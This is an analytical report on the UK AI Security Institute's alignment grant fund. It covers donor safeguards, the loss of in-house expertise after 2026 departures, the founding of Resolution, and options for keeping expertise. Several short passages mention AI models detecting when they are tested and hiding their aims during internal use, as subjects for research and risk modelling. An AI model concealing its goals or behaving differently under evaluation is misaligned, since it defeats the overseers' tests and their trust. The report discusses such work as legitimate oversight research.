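| Donors have no part in scoring | Not in the rules; OpenAI says its money has no influence |
| Donors can't read unsuccessful proposals | Not in the published rules |
| The fund publishes the value of every contribution | Partly; the amounts from Microsoft and Anthropic are missing |
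| The fund publishes which donor paid for each project | Only some cases are known, such as the four Canadian grants |
| The fund lists advisers' ties to AI companies | Partly; Kolter's seat on OpenAI's board is missing |
| Grantees have a written right to publish | No general right; it depends on the project and the funder |
| A limit on the share of money from companies | None known |
| Only public money pays for research on the donors' own models | None known |
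| Staff who test a company's models don't ask it for donations | None known |

Several of these steps would take very little work. AISI could publish the missing amounts and complete the list of advisers' positions in an afternoon unless the donors objected, and an objection would itself be informative. A right to publish matters more to researchers than these disclosures. It could allow a short delay to fix a dangerous flaw, as computer security researchers already allow, but no donor should be able to block a paper.

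A limit on company money is harder to set. A limit of 25% of cash would have allowed all of OpenAI's grant but perhaps not much more from Microsoft. A low limit also means fewer projects whenever public money is short. A limit would be most useful for a fund that runs year after year, because officials would know that no company could close it by leaving.

The best way for AISI to keep company money from tilting its agenda may be to write the call and rank the proposals before accepting any. A donation could then only add projects to the list of winners. OpenAI's late arrival in the first round seems to have worked roughly like this, whether or not AISI planned it, but Anthropic and AWS joined before applications opened. Companies might be reluctant to commit money before they know what the fund will support. They could read the finished ranking before deciding how much to give, as long as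 the money went to the next projects on the list and not to the ones they liked.

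## Keeping expertise inside the institute

Even a government that pays for every alignment grant itself can run a poor fund if it lacks people who know which research is worth funding. At AISI, the alignment team had much of that knowledge, but several of its members left in 2026, including the person who ran the fund's operations.

### Why doing research helps an institute use other people's

The economist Wesley Cohen and the management scholar Daniel Levinthal gave the idea of absorptive capacity its best-known form in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). They wrote about companies, where doing research to develop products also prepares scientists to use other people's results. A battery engineer may see from an abstract that a new material matters, which an accountant could miss even after reading the whole paper.

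Because this knowledge builds on itself, a company that stops working in a fast-moving field may not notice the developments that should bring it back. It also can't buy the knowledge quickly in an emergency. Experts are useful partly because they know the organisation, for example which colleague needs a result and what they could do with it. Cohen and Levinthal also warn against relying on one person to follow outside research for everyone, since the others need some shared knowledge to understand that person.

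Their own evidence is indirect. They found that American manufacturers did more research when outside knowledge was harder to learn, which makes sense if learning is part of the purpose of research. *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D* (2004), by Rachel Griffith, Stephen Redding and John Van Reenen, looks at the results of research instead. It compares industries in twelve rich countries and finds that those behind the most productive country caught up faster if they spent more on research.

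A study of drug companies by Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson (1998) is closer to AISI's position, because these companies depend heavily on publicly funded science. Those whose scientists wrote more papers with publicly funded researchers were better at discovering drugs. A well-run company might do both for other reasons, so this doesn't prove that the contact caused the success. None of these studies covers a government department either, but officials probably need at least as much background as drug companies do to use academic research.

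### Where a fund needs its own experts

Writing a list of research questions requires somebody who knows which problems are open and which are badly stated. For instance, an official who copied the faulty definition from the early version of the prover-estimator proof into a call for proposals would have invited applicants to build on a mistake. A theorist who followed the subject might have spotted the fault and offered it to applicants as a problem to solve. A fund can borrow other organisations' lists, but some of the best come from AI companies, and a government may not want those companies to set its agenda.

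Judging proposals is easier to share with outsiders, and AISI included them in its final decisions, but only after its own staff had drawn up the shortlist. Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) studied peer review at the US National Institutes of Health and found that reviewers were better informed about proposals close to their own work but also biased in favour of them. The better information improved decisions slightly more than the bias harmed them.

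An experiment by Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues (2016) found the opposite bias, with reviewers giving lower marks to proposals close to their own expertise. So a fund can't assume its experts will lean a particular way. It should use reviewers who know the subject but not let any one of them decide alone.

Noticing that a project is failing also takes expertise. Suppose a team meets its milestone by showing that debate raises human judges' accuracy from 60% to 75%. The debaters had read a document that the judges hadn't seen. A specialist would recognise this as the easy case, in which debate was already known to help. An official without this background would see a good result and approve the payment.

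Turning results into policy is the hardest job to give to outsiders. If the Tübingen researchers showed that a new model could tell when it was being tested, officials might have only days to decide whether AISI's results were still valid. That would depend on how AISI had run its tests, and some of the details might be secret. Irving told 80,000 Hours that closeness to the national security services was one of AISI's main advantages over an AI company, because some of the information needed to understand the risks comes from them.

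### The departures of 2026

In May 2026 Irving announced that he would leave AISI and move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He had mixed feelings, and in *Reflections on AISI* he described the institute as his favourite job so far. He later told 80,000 Hours that it was better for his partner to be in the United States, and that London and the Bay Area were the two places where he could do his work. He didn't mention a disagreement about the fund or AISI's research in either account.

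By 11 June he and his co-founders had launched a non-profit called Sequent, which they later renamed Resolution. The co-founders included Alex Holness-Tofts, who had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. Four of the founders came from Timaeus, a research group that uses a mathematical approach called singular learning theory to study how neural networks learn. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on it.

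Resolution did not say how many researchers came from AISI in total, and there seems to be no public explanation of why each of them left. In its launch post, Resolution argues for a new kind of organisation, which is a reason to join one, but does not complain about working in government.

The founders hoped to raise $100–150 million at first. Coefficient Giving, their only funder so far, granted them $160 million. According to Resolution, $108 million of this is guaranteed and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing they need. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's donation to the Alignment Project, $160 million is about £119 million, more than four times the value of all the Alignment Project's grants and almost exactly what the government added to AISI's budget in October 2026.

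Resolution merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff by August, according to its notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. It wants 40 to 80 staff within two years of its launch. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI's alignment team had bet on building up the research field. Resolution still wants plenty of researchers but is betting more on automation.

### The missing second round

When the UK government announced the first awards in February 2026, it said that a second round was "due to open this summer". In March, the AI Security Institute still expected applications to reopen that summer. By 13 August it had changed its website to say that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, and there seems to be no public explanation elsewhere.

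The departures happened between the March and August notices and could easily have led AISI to drop the round. A new round would have needed specialists to read applications and coach applicants, and AISI had just lost the person who ran the last one. But AISI had also committed all of the first round's money, and the extra £120 million came only in October, too late for a summer call. The partners may not have offered to contribute again, or AISI may have wanted its staff to concentrate on testing after the summer's security incidents. AISI could also have dropped the round before anyone resigned.

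If the departures were the reason, waiting was probably the right decision, because running a fund without staff who can judge the proposals does more harm than closing it. The notice applied only to 2026, so AISI may still run another alignment round later.

It is also unclear who now manages the 60 grants. In August, the fund still promised applicants on its website that AISI's alignment team would support them throughout their projects, but that text may be out of date. AISI hasn't published the names of the research sponsors, so outsiders can't tell how many grantees lost theirs. Some sponsors may have come from other teams.

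The AI Security Institute listed one vacancy under the heading "Alignment" on 12 October, for someone to lead work on agentic AI risk modelling and mitigations. The new group does not appear to be a replacement for the old alignment team, since AISI was already recruiting for it in March, two months before Irving's announcement. AISI's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* (2026) names Benjamin Hilton, who had headed the alignment team, as the hiring manager and Irving as an adviser. It lists the alignment team as one of the groups that the new staff would work with.

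The new group's job is to work out in detail how AI agents could cause serious harm and what the government could do to prevent it. For example, its researchers might describe how a model could hide its aims while a company uses it internally, then decide which tests AISI's other teams should run to check whether this is realistic. AISI wanted them to draw on the national security community and to look beyond traditional alignment and control research. This work suits a government institute better than the theory of debate does. But a specialist in containing dangerous agents may know little about whether a training method makes them safe.

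The Red Team still has its group that tests existing models for misalignment, according to AISI's *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, and AISI was recruiting for it again in October. The institute therefore seems to have kept its ability to detect misalignment, but it is much less clear whether anyone there can still judge research on preventing it.

| Question | What is public | What isn't |
|---|---|---|
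| Why did Irving leave? | Family reasons, which he has given twice | |
| Why did his colleagues leave? | Resolution's case for a new organisation | Their individual reasons |
| Why was there no second round in summer 2026? | AISI announced it in February and called it unlikely by August | The reason |
| Who manages the 60 grants? | The website still offered the alignment team's help in August | Whether grantees have new sponsors |
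| What has the alignment team become? | A vacancy in risk modelling appears under its heading | Its size, and whether anyone still works on theory |

### What survives when the experts leave

Grants are less vulnerable to staff departures than in-house research is. A grant agreement continues if its sponsor resigns, and AISI can keep paying as long as the milestone reports arrive. At the prices assumed earlier, the £27 million fund bought about 211 years of research, and nearly all of it can go ahead without the people who chose the projects. If AISI had spent the same money on one large team that then left together, it would have lost most of the remaining work.

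But the projects may become less useful to the government. If Silverstein and Ganguli, for instance, can't get their training method to steer models towards aligned solutions, they might reasonably spend the second year making it faster. A sponsor who understands the subject would ask how a faster method helps with alignment, but a new sponsor with a background in cybersecurity might not. The longest projects could drift like this until early 2028.

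The people best qualified to read the results may now be at Resolution, which employs some of the team behind the fund's research agenda. This is good for the field, since those people can build on the results and Resolution plans to publish most of its work. It's less helpful to a minister who asks in 2027 whether a company's safety case for a new model is convincing. Irving may be able to advise on that, but his organisation hopes to work closely with the same companies.

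Employing more than one expert in each subject helps, but less than it seems. Suppose each expert has a 20% chance of leaving in any year and AISI doesn't replace them. If one person covers a subject, there is a 36% chance that nobody will cover it after two years. With two people, the chance falls to 13%, but only if they decide independently. Close colleagues who share a research agenda may be especially likely to leave together to start an organisation, so the second expert should work in another team if possible.

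AISI's alignment team did the in-house research and also ran the fund, so the same resignations weakened both. A government that funds outside research partly as insurance against losing its own researchers should make sure the fund can continue without them. At minimum, the fund's operations need a deputy who isn't on the research team.

### One large organisation or many grants

The founders of Resolution think alignment research needs an organisation much larger than a typical grantee, mainly because ideas from different areas can fill one another's gaps. For example, learning theory might show when during training a developer can most easily change a model's behaviour, but not what that behaviour should be. Scalable oversight might provide that guidance, but its researchers need to know what models are likely to learn. The founders say they saw ideas combine in this way when AISI's alignment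 team worked with Timaeus.

Such exchanges take time when the researchers are in different places. If separate groups share ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they have about six chances to learn from one another. Colleagues who meet every week would have more than 150. Only some of those meetings will be useful, but the difference matters if the founders are right about the deadline.

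A large organisation can also spread costs that a small one can't afford. Its research teams can share one system secure enough for the best AI models, as well as the software that lets those models run experiments and check proofs. If one team finds that its models make mistakes that people miss, the others can look for the same problem in their own work.

If the guaranteed $108 million lasts three years and pays for an average of 50 people, Resolution will spend about £540,000 a year on each, more than twice the £222,300 assumed for a researcher at AISI. It intends to pay well and spend heavily on computing. The Alignment Project's usual maximum grant would cover Resolution's spending for less than two weeks, so a fund of that type couldn't have created it.

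The argument for many separate grants is that nobody knows which approach will work. Resolution tries to address this by giving a handful of research directors substantial freedom over their own teams, but they all report to Irving, and one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, pays for everything. If either misjudged an approach, that approach might disappear from the whole organisation. The Alignment Project spread its money over 60 teams in eight countries, although one small group of officials had shortlisted them.

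Resolution also competes with other organisations for experienced researchers. The founders admit that a shortage of these researchers is already holding back the funding of new organisations, and that they may make the shortage worse. They don't plan to hire early-career researchers who need a lot of mentoring, which they acknowledge could leave younger researchers with fewer opportunities.

AISI is particularly vulnerable to losing senior researchers. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the institute finds it much easier to hire talented junior staff than senior researchers, and that the juniors can sometimes benefit from more experienced advice. When a senior researcher moves to Resolution, alignment research may lose little because that person goes on doing it, but AISI loses a researcher who could also judge other people's work and mentor junior staff.

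Irving argues that safety researchers at AI companies should consider moving to governments or non-profits, because the companies already have so many that each additional one adds less. By the same reasoning, the last few alignment theorists in a government institute are worth more there than almost anywhere else. His argument is about individual moves, and he says it would be bad if everybody left the companies at once.

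There are still good reasons to want some of these people outside government. Resolution stayed independent of the AI companies so that it could speak out if it found only obstacles to alignment. Civil servants can publish research, but the Civil Service Code would make it difficult for them to campaign against a minister's AI policy. Resolution also plans to use a small part of its grant to fund other researchers, and to encourage donors to support smaller organisations. These steps will help with funding, but funding is no longer the field's scarcest resource, and they won't produce more senior researchers.

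### Ways to keep the expertise

| Remedy | What the institute gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | A better chance of keeping and attracting senior staff | Can't match company shares; doesn't help people who leave for other reasons |
| Advisory roles | Access to what former staff know | Limited time and possible conflicts of interest |
| Secondments | Current knowledge from universities and other organisations | People leave by design |
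| Minimum in-house team | Its own judgement, all year round | Hard to maintain if colleagues leave together |
| Separate non-profit | More freedom over hiring and funding | Moves the expertise out of the department |

Raising pay costs much less than running a fund. Paying five senior researchers £50,000 more each would cost about £290,000 a year with payroll tax, or roughly 2% of the Alignment Project's budget over two years. AISI could do this through its technical allowance. But it would still pay less than its competitors, because Resolution pays well above what non-profits and universities normally offer, and AI companies pay even more.

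Money also wouldn't have solved the problem Irving described. A permanent post in California might have, although he may have wanted to start his own organisation anyway. AISI's job advertisement in March offered only occasional remote work abroad, while Resolution employs people in Berkeley, London and Melbourne. Some government work has to be done in a secure building in Britain, but AISI could let a few specialists read grant proposals and advise researchers from elsewhere.

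Irving planned to go on advising AISI and offered to talk to candidates for senior posts there. This helps because he knows why the institute chose its projects and can persuade people whom a civil service advertisement wouldn't reach. But he has a new organisation, Resolution, to run, so he can't hold monthly calls with dozens of grantees. Resolution could also apply for AISI's money or give grants to the same researchers. AISI should therefore keep its advisers away from any funding round that their own employers could enter.

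Secondments would suit subjects in which AISI can't recruit permanent staff. An economist might spend two years at the institute while keeping a university job, and go back knowing what governments need. If one secondee started every six months, AISI would always have four and would never lose more than one at a time. The institute already allows this kind of employment, but secondees from AI companies would be a problem because AISI tests their employers' models. The staff exchanges that Britain and Canada are considering would help both countries only if each has expertise the other can learn from.

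The most important remedy is for the institute to always keep a minimum team. Supervising 60 grants at half a day a month each takes about 1.6 full-time researchers. A team of five could do this in a third of its time and spend the rest on its own research, which would keep its knowledge current. At the rate assumed earlier, the team would cost £1.1 million a year, or about 8% of the fund over two years. It should record why each project won its grant and what result would count against the project, so that a successor could take over.

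Such a team needs at least one senior person. When Irving announced his departure, he invited experienced candidates to take over his job, and in October the institute was still collecting expressions of interest from possible research directors. AISI could also decide in advance not to open a new call while the team has fewer than, say, three qualified members. Partners would then know why a call was delayed, and ministers would have a reason to fill the posts.

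### A non-profit outside the department

The most ambitious remedy is to move the research out of the civil service. The government took this approach to another AI risk in October 2026, when it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) presents it as a way to strengthen Britain's defences against biological threats. The lab will be an independent non-profit, and the government hopes philanthropists will add to its public funding. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes creating institutions outside existing departments as the government's emerging strategy for AI.

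The government wants the lab to attract staff from companies and universities and to have enough autonomy to work at a company's pace, according to the full announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer. It compares the lab with AISI in this respect, even though AISI is part of a department. It hasn't said whether the lab will pay more. A non-profit can usually set its own salaries and employ people abroad more easily than a ministry, so a non-profit alignment lab might have kept some of the people AISI lost.

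The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, is formally independent, but it depends on public funding and ministers have pressed it to change its priorities. According to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, after the chief executive resigned, managers reportedly told staff that work on health and the environment might continue with money from elsewhere, but later said the institute had to focus on the government's priorities. An alignment lab that relied on one government department could face the same pressure.

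The biosecurity lab will also depend on OpenAI and Anthropic for credits and access to their models. That may be acceptable for a lab that uses AI to detect outbreaks, but it would be much more awkward for one that might have to report that these companies' training methods don't work.

Biosecurity research also has users in government who can judge the results. The lab will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the military's science laboratory, all of which employ biologists. Alignment research has no such users except AISI. If the government moved all of its alignment researchers into a new non-profit, nobody left in government could judge their work.

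A new alignment lab would also recruit from the same small group of senior people as Resolution. The government could get much of the benefit more cheaply by giving Resolution or a similar organisation a grant for specific work, such as testing whether a safety case would hold for a real model. It would still need a few people of its own to decide what work to commission and recognise poor results.
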